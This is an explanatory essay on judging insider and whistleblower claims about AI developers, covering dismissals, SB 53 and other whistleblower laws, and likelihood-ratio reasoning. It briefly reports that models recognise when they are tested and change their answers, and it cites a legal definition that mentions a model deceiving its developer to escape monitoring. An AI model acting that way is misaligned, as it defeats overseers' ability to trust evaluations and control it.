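The same act can also be useful safety work and a breach of policy. Korbak needed to exchange information with METR to do his job, but an unapproved channel could still have put secrets at risk. The best test of a dismissal is usually how the company treated others who did the same thing. OpenAI's investigators questioned more people than the three it dismissed, so the company may have the information to make that comparison, which the public lacks.

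A company's silence is also ambiguous. thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to disclose what it found. He adds that being explicit with Aschenbrenner made the company look worse, which would give it a reason to say less next time. The researchers have said much more publicly than OpenAI about what happened, but that doesn't necessarily make their account right.

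Several people argue that the pattern of dismissals should count against OpenAI. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that OpenAI dismissed the three two days after its president signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to work with outside evaluators. Koch and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, and Turner was in a dispute of his own with Google. Their argument gives readers a reason to press OpenAI for evidence, but the number of contested dismissals does not establish whether any of them was a pretext.

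### How a dismissal changes the evidence

Dismissal can give an employee new reasons to criticise the company, such as anger, a damaged reputation or a planned lawsuit. These reasons don't affect statements made before the dismissal, so Balesni's August proposal is better evidence of his concerns about monitoring than anything he wrote in October. Dismissed employees also have less reason to stay quiet, because the company can no longer threaten their jobs.

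Being dismissed does not make a researcher's earlier first-hand observations less accurate. If a dismissed researcher names a test and a date, the test log is equally good evidence whether or not they resent the dismissal. Their motive matters more when they describe what an executive intended, because there may be no record to check.

Colleagues may become more cautious even if the company had a good reason for a dismissal. They see the penalty without knowing what conduct led to it, so they may avoid anything that seems similar. Korbak and colleagues argue that if behaviour that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone must guess what is allowed. The Hans India reports that Wang later said she was worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. The three are reporting what colleagues told them, and an anonymous staff survey would be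 better evidence of how widespread the fear is.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing any individual by publishing which channels staff may use with outside evaluators and what they may share. thezvi considers such clear rules an important early test of whether OpenAI means what it says about open discussion.

### What California's SB 53 protects

Under SB 53, as FindLaw publishes it, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee", or use a contract to silence one, for reporting either of two things:

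1. The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
2. The developer has broken the act's own rules, such as the duty to follow its published framework.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, not proof. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from stolen model weights, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the group of covered employees hard to define. It might include anyone working on information security or only part of a safety team, depending on how broadly the definition is read, but it excludes contractors.

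Under the definitions, as published by FindLaw, the danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that an employee who foresaw a risk of 49 deaths might therefore have no protection, and that several smaller incidents might not count even if together they killed hundreds.

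Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR and journalists are not on the list. An employee who wants to tell an outside evaluator about a problem usually needs the company's permission, which is one reason Korbak and his colleagues asked for clearer rules.

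Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. Directors could therefore learn of problems that management had not mentioned. However, employees can use the channel if they report in good faith, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI warns that an employee could use the channel legitimately and still have no claim if the company identified and punished them.

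The act makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee first has to show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can also temporarily block the punishment, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues before deciding.

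Those rules would suit the October dispute, because OpenAI would have to produce evidence of the further breach if the researchers got past the first step. They might fail at that step, though, because they would need to show that they had reported a catastrophic danger or a violation to one of the permitted recipients. Balesni discussed his monitoring proposal with a director and a senior executive, but recommending an industry agreement may not count as reporting a specific danger. The executive who opposed adult mode would probably have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because child-safety problems in a chatbot don't fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

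### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

Critics mainly object that lawmakers cut the protection back just before passing the bill. San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts covered every employee, contractor, board member and corporate officer, but that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protection to employees in safety roles. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended covering contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, thought the narrower scope threatened accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, said a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to predict so much damage.

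Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the protected internal channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but agreed that the law fell short. Low penalties are another weakness. According to LawAI, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with $1 million for other violations of the act. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more.

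Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise by saying that protecting too many people would lead more of them to abuse the law, and that developers had a real concern about their trade secrets. The worry about abuse is reasonable, but trade secrets seem a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and responsible people inside the company, not publication. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a bold step to protect reports about practices that might not break any law, though laws for aviation, car and rail workers already protected such reports.

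The protection applies even when an employee reports a violation of the act that has hurt nobody. San Francisco Public Press goes too far in its criticism when it describes the protection as applying only after harm has happened or when an employee predicts a catastrophe. The newspaper bases its reading on the definition of a critical safety incident, but the statute uses that definition to decide which employees it covers, not to limit what they may report.

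California's general whistleblower law also protects employees outside SB 53's own definition. It covers any employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken a law and tells a government agency or a responsible person at work. According to LawAI, such violations now include failing to follow the framework that SB 53 requires and making a materially misleading statement about it. A junior engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting a breach of the framework, but may not be when reporting a grave danger that the framework overlooked.

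### European rules and the AI Office's tool

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people than California's SB 53 does. It protects contractors, shareholders, board members, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect family members, which could discourage reports in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

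Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach, whether they report it within the company or to an authority. It also protects them if they go public, mainly when an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time or when there is an imminent danger to the public.

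The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches and answer follow-up questions anonymously. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report, but it is much less clear that European law would protect them if an American employer dismissed them under an American contract.

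### The federal bill and New York's proposals

No federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who warn about dangerous AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let others steal AI technology, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has applied this test to government employees for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also prevent companies from using a contract signed beforehand to force these disputes into private arbitration.

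In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the original bill as already covering them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. That bill was still pending on 5 November.

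*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the defence bill. If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

New York state law already protects employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Lawmakers relied on that law instead of copying SB 53's narrower protection into the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

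The New York City Council bill would give whistleblowers a share of fines, but the federal bill offers no reward. A reward could help someone who expects to lose valuable equity, but it would also give companies a reason to question the person's motives. Under the city bill, a whistleblower would receive nothing unless the company had broken a rule for which the city could fine it.

### One employee under each law

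Suppose an employee believes their company released a model without an evaluation it had promised to run. They have seen messages suggesting this but not the full test record. They cannot name a law the company has broken, and they do not think a catastrophe is imminent.

| Law, as of early December 2026 | Would it protect the employee's report? |
|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and the general whistleblower law, in force | Probably, if the company's legal framework required the evaluation or the company falsely said it had run it. Otherwise only if the employee is in a covered role and reasonably sees a catastrophic danger. |
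| EU whistleblower directive, in force | Probably for someone working in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable models. Doubtful for someone working in the United States. |
| New York state law, in force | Only if the employee reasonably believes that the missing evaluation leaves a substantial and specific danger, or that the company broke a law. |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act or its defence-bill version, pending | Not yet. If passed, it would mainly help if the employee could explain what danger the evaluation was meant to detect. |
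| New York City reward bill, proposed | It would offer money only if the report led to a fine. |

In California, whether the law protects an employee who reports a broken safety promise depends heavily on which document contains the promise. At OpenAI, SB 53 covers an evaluation that the Frontier Governance Framework requires, but perhaps not one that only the Preparedness Framework requires. The employee should therefore keep dated copies of both documents and compare them with what OpenAI published about its tests. If OpenAI falsely stated that it had completed the evaluation, that could be a violation even if the evaluation was voluntary.

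A protected report may never become public evidence. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. This exemption protects both the employee and the company's secrets, but if the attorney general investigated and took no action, outsiders might never learn that anyone had complained.

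## Who speaks out: selection, motives and partial views

Even if the law protected every insider equally, the people who spoke publicly would not be a representative sample of an AI company's staff. Their accounts can mislead because of selection (which employees speak), motive (why they speak) or vantage point (what they could see). Arguments about a critic's credibility often fail to separate these problems. For example, an employee with no grudge may describe a decision wrongly because she missed a meeting that a bitter colleague attended.

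| | Too harsh | Too mild | Silent on what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The most worried staff are the likeliest to leave and speak | The company chooses which employees talk to the press | Those who attended the decisive meeting have the most to lose by describing it |
| Motive | A dismissed employee takes a mistake for bad intent | A former employee still owns shares or needs a reference | A campaigner for a new law sees no use in describing how the company broke an old rule |
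| Vantage point | A tester reports a flaw and never learns that colleagues fixed it | A researcher assumes that another team ran the test | An engineer never sees the release review |

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing AI development later and did not call for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) reports that senior executives also signed, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

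On launch day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the public list of signatories. It had 1,134 names or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names. Jacob Coxon gave his name, six weeks before he announced his resignation from Anthropic. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, later put the total at 1,386, and Korbak and colleagues put OpenAI's share at 394.

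Wang guessed, in a post quoted by thezvi, that about 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier labs had signed the letter. Andrew Trask's estimate, which thezvi relays in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is much lower. Trask divided the first day's signatures by each company's number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI, 1.9 percent for Google and 4 percent for the three together. Later signatures explain only part of the difference. Wang's guess implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, whereas Trask counted more than 26,000 people at three companies. Wang may have meant only technical staff.

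Suppose Wang was right and 9 percent signed. The share of staff who agree with the letter then depends on how many of those who agree went on to sign it:

share who agree = 9% ÷ share of agreeing staff who signed

Nine percent of staff signed, but judging from that rate alone, the share who agree could be anywhere from 9 to 100 percent. If everyone who agreed signed, 9 percent of staff agree. If half of them signed, 18 percent do, and if one in five signed, 45 percent do.

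People who agree with a letter may not sign it because they never see it, dislike petitions or worry about how their manager will react. Others may refuse because they think it doesn't go far enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the letter was "softpedaling", and an employee who shared his view might have declined to sign. The 9 percent is a minimum for support only if every signatory meant it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so some staff may have signed because their bosses had.

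For the same reasons, Anthropic's higher rate does not show that its staff are three times as likely as OpenAI's to agree. Its chief executive and several co-founders signed, which may have encouraged others. thezvi also thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. He noticed that SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, was missing, which could mean that its employees disagreed, felt unable to sign or were never invited.

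An anonymous survey would give a much narrower range than 9 to 100 percent, provided staff trusted the promise of anonymity. Suppose an outside body picked 500 employees at random, 400 replied, and 60 percent of those agreed with the letter. If the 100 who did not reply all disagreed, the share among the 500 would be 48 percent, and if they all agreed, it would be 68 percent. Chance differences between the sample and the whole workforce would widen this range by a few points.

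A survey could also ask whether people had seen their company skip a promised safety test, but that question would be better put to everyone who works on testing and release, because a random sample could easily miss a breach that few people knew about. If three people in a company of 10,000 knew, a sample of 400 would have only about a 12 percent chance of including any of them.

The signatories also disagree about how much they want AI to slow down. In comments that thezvi collected, one OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping", while Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Neither the comments nor the letter address whether developers keep their safety commitments. The letter does not mention a safety framework or accuse any developer of breaking a promise, and Amodei, who signed it, was presumably not accusing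 his own company of anything.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives a better idea of how often employees are the ones who reveal misconduct. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. According to a 2009 manuscript of the article, they began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million, and several other kinds of cases. That left 216 alleged frauds. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may have involved mistakes rather than deceit.

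The researchers read roughly 800 news items per case to work out who had first brought the problem to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's own management or board:

| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
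| Securities regulator (SEC) | 7% |

Employees were the largest single group in the study, but they exposed only about 26 of the frauds. The count depends on judgements about whom to credit, and an earlier draft (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) put the employees' share at 19 percent. The researchers also admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist they credited, which would make the true share higher. They credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, with exposing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The press called Watkins, an Enron executive, the whistleblower, but the researchers think she added details to a scandal that was already emerging.

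In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee alleged that they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties as a result. Dyck and colleagues warn that people who speak up have probably decided that doing so is worth the consequences, so those who stay silent might have faced worse penalties for speaking.

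Later work makes the 17 percent look less reassuring. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. By comparing these companies with others, the researchers estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, with estimates ranging from 29 to 52 percent depending on the definition of misconduct. Combining the two studies' figures would suggest that employees exposed only around 6 percent of all frauds, but this is at best a rough guide because the studies used different definitions and samples.

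AI developers' safety promises may be even harder to police this way. A fraud at a listed company eventually costs shareholders money, and they sue. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, nobody has lost anything, so there may be no lawsuit for a researcher to count. But many AI employees care intensely about safety, which could make them more willing to speak than an accountant who finds a false invoice.

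Money also affects who comes forward. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, and such fraud is common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare cases in the 2009 manuscript, but 14 percent of those in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the job protection Congress introduced in 2002 had a similar effect, and in the 2007 draft they reported that rewards had not increased frivolous suits. Their results support rewards such as the one in the New York City bill, though a witness who could collect a large reward will face questions about motive.

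### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hold back

People who criticise a former employer may be angry with it, have joined a competitor or an advocacy group, have held strong views about AI before they arrived, or enjoy the attention. Todor Markov, for example, was already working at Anthropic when he accused Sam Altman of lying to OpenAI's staff. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, which would have more work if developers accepted more outside testing. Both men could be sincere, and people often choose a new employer because they already agree with it.

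Former employees also have reasons to say less. They may own shares in the company, need references in a small industry and have friends who still work there. Coxon has several of these ties. As a teenager he was on the UK team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three of its six members went on to work for AI labs, Hindustan Times reports. In London he went to parties in the same building as Logan Graham, who later represented Anthropic at the New York hearing where Coxon testified. Coxon may also have a reason to soften his criticism, since he told a Stanford audience in November that he was not sure leaving had been right and that he might go back to a lab, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

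Coxon's shares in OpenAI attracted more criticism. At Stanford, the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether keeping them undermined Coxon's credibility. Coxon called the shares "blood money", admitted that giving them up would help his argument and said that he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name.

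The shares make Coxon look inconsistent, but they are a weak reason to think he exaggerated. If his warnings led governments to restrict OpenAI, he would lose money. A cynic could answer that warning people a technology might end the world also advertises its power to investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, so his warning did not scare everyone off. It isn't obvious which way such a warning moves a share price, so Coxon's holding is a poor guide to whether he believes it. His pledge also gives a financial interest to organisations in the field where he may look for work.

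### The claim that a network coordinates departures

Some critics make the broader accusation that people linked to effective altruism planned Coxon's departure. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, and many of its supporters consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who entered the industry and then chose his moment to attack it, with the help of a well-organised network. Goertzel is an AI researcher who wants to build AGI, so he has a stake in the argument.

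Goertzel offers several pieces of evidence. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, which had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. The next year, according to the Capital Research Center, he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation that provides much of the movement's funding. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, has for years advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from the inside. Coxon also said he hoped to do the kind of work done by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI.

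Coxon replies that he decided alone and took advice only afterwards, and some details of his career fit that account better than Goertzel's. Will DePue, a former colleague, told Hindustan Times that Coxon was a "normal researcher", and he was not known for speaking out about safety. A friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous, but he stayed. He also took a long time to start trying to change OpenAI, which would be surprising if he had joined for that purpose.

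Goertzel is probably right that Coxon's fears came before his job, since Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. Sympathetic researchers also helped spread his post. But neither fact shows that anyone else planned the resignation. Messages from before Coxon decided to leave could show this, but Goertzel does not produce any. He describes the exact size of the scholarship as "online gossip", because the foundation's records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

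A network can influence who speaks out even if each person decides independently. Nonprofits that worry about AI can offer a departing researcher advice, publicity and perhaps a job, which makes leaving less frightening for people who share their views. A researcher who is angry about something else, such as careless handling of users' data, may have no similar support. The public would then hear more about the risk of extinction than about ordinary lapses.

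Motive matters more when a source, such as a dismissed employee, offers a judgement than when they describe a recorded event, because anger can affect how they interpret tone, priorities and half-remembered conversations. Similarly, Goertzel's dislike of effective altruism is a reason to be careful with his claim that the resignation was an orchestrated strategy, but it has no bearing on whether Good Ventures paid for a scholarship. Motive can still affect which documents a person releases, so genuine emails may mislead if an angry employee chose them.

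### What each insider could see

Coxon worked on pretraining, so he saw only the early part of a model's development. DePue told Hindustan Times that "Jacob is building the brain" before someone else trains it to behave in the real world. Many of the decisive safety tests take place after pretraining, so Coxon's favourable remark about Anthropic covers only a small part of what the company had promised. Need-to-know rules like OpenAI's similarly limit what other employees can see.

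An insider with a narrow view can still disclose something important. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon said models now recognise when someone is testing them and take this into account in their answers, and that this had become routine in his work. His account bears directly on how far anyone should trust a good test result, and he did not need to attend release meetings to give it.

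An insider's knowledge also goes out of date. In November Coxon accused Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, as early as the following year. He had left the company more than two months earlier, and plans change quickly in this industry. He may have heard about such a plan while he worked there, or he may have been drawing on public statements, in which case he was no better informed than an attentive outsider. Former employees can help by saying when and how they learned what they disclose.

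Safety staff "see risks before anyone else", in the words of Korbak and colleagues, but they may not see how the company deals with those risks. For example, a tester might report a way round a model's safeguards, and an engineer on another team might fix it. If nobody tells the tester, she may later say in good faith that the company released the model with the flaw. Or a manager might mark the problem as solved without a proper fix, and the tester would then give the company credit it did not deserve. Checking any changes the engineer made and repeating the test would show which had happened.

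Misunderstandings about permission can arise in the same way. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, discussed his monitoring proposal outside OpenAI with the understanding that senior people at the company supported it. He could report what they told him but couldn't observe their conversations with each other.

### Current employees who defend the company

Current staff can correct some of these errors. They know whether the company fixed a problem after a critic left, which rules are in force now and whether a public story has confused two models. Their defence of the company is most useful when it includes details that others can check.

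Current employees also have reasons to speak well of the company. It pays them, they may be waiting for shares to vest, and their friends work there. They may need permission to discuss anything that would damage its reputation. Selection also distorts their accounts, because people who lost confidence in the company have often left. In a hypothetical team of twenty, ten people trust the company's safety work and ten do not. If six of the doubters and one of the others leave, nine of the thirteen who remain, or 69 percent, will trust it, while six of the seven who left will not. Outsiders who listen only to current staff or only to former staff will get the wrong impression of a team that was evenly split.

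A defence of a company counts for more when the speaker also criticises it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the company's efforts while admitting that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Tomek Korbak defended OpenAI over the cause of Astra's reduced monitorability while saying he was unhappy with much of what it did. A critic's concessions are useful for the same reason. Rosie Campbell, testifying for Musk, said that OpenAI compared well with xAI on safety.

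After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues, thezvi noticed that none of its current employees had commented. They may have agreed with the decision, followed legal advice or feared being dismissed too. A colleague who had read the investigation's findings could have told the public a good deal, but anyone with that access was probably under a duty to keep them confidential.

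## How to corroborate and weigh an insider's claim

A reader who knows that an insider is angry, or saw only part of a company's work, still has to decide how far to believe the allegation. Working through the claim in a fixed order helps keep the reader from judging it by their opinion of the insider before looking at the evidence.

1. State the claim exactly: who did what, to which model, on what date, and which commitment it would break. Split it if it contains several claims.
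2. Decide whether each part is an observed event, a document, hearsay, a judgement or a forecast.
3. Ask how the speaker knows. They may have attended the meeting, read the minutes or heard about it at lunch.
4. Look for records from the time, such as test logs, calendars, release notes and users' complaints.
5. Look for other sources, and find out where each of them got the information.
6. Compare the company's reply with the exact claim.
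7. Decide how far all this should change the estimate, and note what further evidence would change it again.

The order helps prevent two mistakes. A reader who counts sources before asking how each source got the information may count the same rumour several times. A reader who starts with the company's reply may judge the allegation the company chose to answer, which is sometimes not the one the insider made.

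### Putting numbers on an accusation

Likelihood ratios are useful for the last step. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any insider speaks, a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer skipped a promised test. This estimate is the prior. Suppose also that an employee would publicly accuse the developer in 60 percent of cases where it skipped the test and in 10 percent of cases where it did not. An accusation is then six times as likely if the developer skipped the test as if it did not, so the ratio is 6.

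Of 1,000 developers in this position, 200 would have skipped the test, and 120 of those would face an accusation. Another 80 would face a false accusation, out of the 800 that ran the test. So 120 of the 200 accusations would be true, and hearing one should raise the estimate from 20 to 60 percent. The calculation is quicker in odds:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

20:80 × 6 = 120:80, or 60%

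A second independent account of equal strength multiplies the odds by six again, giving 720:80, or 90 percent. But if the second person is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 60 percent, because that person would have said the same thing whether or not the first was right.

| What the reader has heard | Combined ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 20% |
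| One account | 6 | 60% |
| The same account, repeated by someone else | 6 | 60% |
| A second account that is partly independent, with a ratio of 2 | 12 | 75% |
| A second, fully independent account | 36 | 90% |

The weight of an insider's claim depends on how likely people would be to make it if it were true and, as is easy to forget, how likely they would be to make it if it were false. Staff at a careful company might also complain that launch dates always beat safety. If they did so 40 percent of the time, against 60 percent at a careless company, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, and the complaint would raise the estimated probability that the company is careless from 20 to 27 percent. An accusation that names a test and a date usually deserves a higher ratio, because a log could show that it was false.

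Readers could object that "60 percent" is falsely precise, because nobody has measured how often employees of AI companies make true or false accusations. The objection is right as a warning against relying on a single figure. Priors from 10 to 30 percent and likelihood ratios from 3 to 10 might all be defensible, and they produce answers from 25 to 81 percent.

However, someone who calls an allegation "credible" is making the same guesses without stating them. Using numbers makes the assumptions visible and helps people find out why they disagree. If one reader starts at 10 percent and another at 30, they should look at the developer's past record. If they differ over the ratio, they should find out how the speaker knows about the alleged events. The choice of numbers also matters less as the evidence improves. If a company's admission multiplied the odds by another 100, the range of 25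 to 81 percent would narrow to between 97 and 99.8 percent.

### When two accounts are really one

When two insiders make the same claim, one way to test whether their accounts are independent is to ask whether the second would still have made it if the first had been mistaken. Ilya Sutskever's memo fails this test in its allegation about the GPT-4 Turbo review, which he took from Mira Murati.

Two people can be independent sources on one point but not on another. Suppose two employees hear a manager announce that a model has passed its safety review. Because both heard the announcement themselves, their agreement is good evidence that the manager made it. But both depend on the manager for whether the review took place, so on that question there is only one source.

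Former colleagues who discuss an incident for months may come to remember details that only one of them saw. If they already distrusted the same executive, they may also interpret an ambiguous event the same way. Notes or messages that each of them wrote before they compared memories are much better evidence than their later agreement.

Counting repeated press reports as separate evidence can distort a calculation the most. Five articles about one interview should count as one account, so the probability would still be 60 percent. A reader who treated them as five independent accounts would multiply the odds by six for each one and arrive at more than 99.9 percent.

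### What a company's reply reveals

Replies differ greatly in how much they should change an estimate:

- **An admission** is close to conclusive, but only for what the company admits. When Anthropic reported that it had finished its evaluations three days late, that established the delay and not that the evaluations were good.
- **A specific denial with records** can refute a claim outright, provided that outsiders can check the records. A denial with details but no records is worth less, though it tells investigators where to look.
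- **A denial of something not alleged** leaves the claim where it was. When people worried that OpenAI might exclude critics from share sales, the company answered that former staff could sell at the same price wherever they worked.
- **An appeal to confidentiality** may be perfectly legitimate and tells a reader little either way. It is more persuasive if the company lets a trusted outsider see what it is withholding.
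- **Silence** is usually weak evidence, because lawyers often advise it for the innocent and the guilty alike. It counts for more when the company has answered every other question.

OpenAI answered the complaint that it had rushed the testing of GPT-4o with a detailed denial. According to Sun Journal, a company representative said that he had seen in April 2024 that the timing would be tight and had agreed a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration that it had already tested. The team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Calendars and invoices could confirm much of this preparation, but the team might still have had too little time with the final model.

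### The GPT-4 test in India

The best-documented claim about a missed safety review concerns Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint Deployment Safety Board's approval before the test. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

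This allegation contains four claims: that the test took place, that it used GPT-4, that the board had not approved it, and that the board failed to act afterwards. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, so he was well placed to hear about such things. But his central claim, that the board had not approved the test, was secondhand.

Some records from the time support Kokotajlo. Semafor reported early testers' complaints about the chatbot in February 2023 and noted that Microsoft had not at first revealed the test in India. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* relayed evidence from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the test was under way by the end of 2022 and had already run into trouble. Both reports appeared more than a year before Kokotajlo spoke publicly. They are good evidence of the test and the strange behaviour, but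 they do not establish which model Microsoft used or whether anyone had approved the test.

Microsoft at first denied the claim. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. The article's first version, which the NZ Herald carried, included only this denial.

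After publication, Microsoft reversed itself. Shaw said that, after "more research", Microsoft had discovered a "small flight" (a trial on a limited number of users) in which some of Bing's results came from an early version of GPT-4. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

We can estimate how misleading Shaw's first reply was. If we start again at 20 percent and give Kokotajlo's hearsay a ratio of 3, half that of the earlier example, the estimate rises to 43 percent. If a company is four times as likely to issue such a flat denial when a claim is false as when it is true, Shaw's first statement lowers the estimate to 16 percent, which is lower than before Kokotajlo spoke. Shaw's second statement replaces the denial with an admission. If a company is 200 times as likely to make that admission when the claim is true as when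 it is false, the estimate rises above 99 percent.

Even a careful reader in June 2024 could have been wrong for a while by trusting Shaw's denial because it was specific, without asking how he knew. He needed "more research" to find the test, so he had probably not seen the right records the first time. The third step of the method applies to a company's spokesman as much as to its critics.

Several people have since added to the story. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes a 2026 New Yorker investigation in which former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton said the missed review had been "kind of completely ignored". Tasha McCauley, then a director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test.

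Madhyamam Online also says Microsoft confirmed the test after the New Yorker's investigation, but Roose's revised article already included the confirmation in 2024. Microsoft may have confirmed the test twice, but more likely the order of events changed in the retelling. Readers who trust the later date could mistake one confirmation for two.

Piedmont Exedra reports that Rosie Campbell testified in May 2026 as a witness called by Musk's lawyers. By then Microsoft's confirmation had been public for almost two years, so a former employee could describe the test accurately from reading the news. Even under oath, her testimony can independently corroborate the missing review only if she worked on it or heard about it at the time.

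| Part of the story | Status | Main evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bing used an early version of GPT-4 in India | Established | Microsoft's second statement |
| The safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand | Established | Microsoft's second statement |
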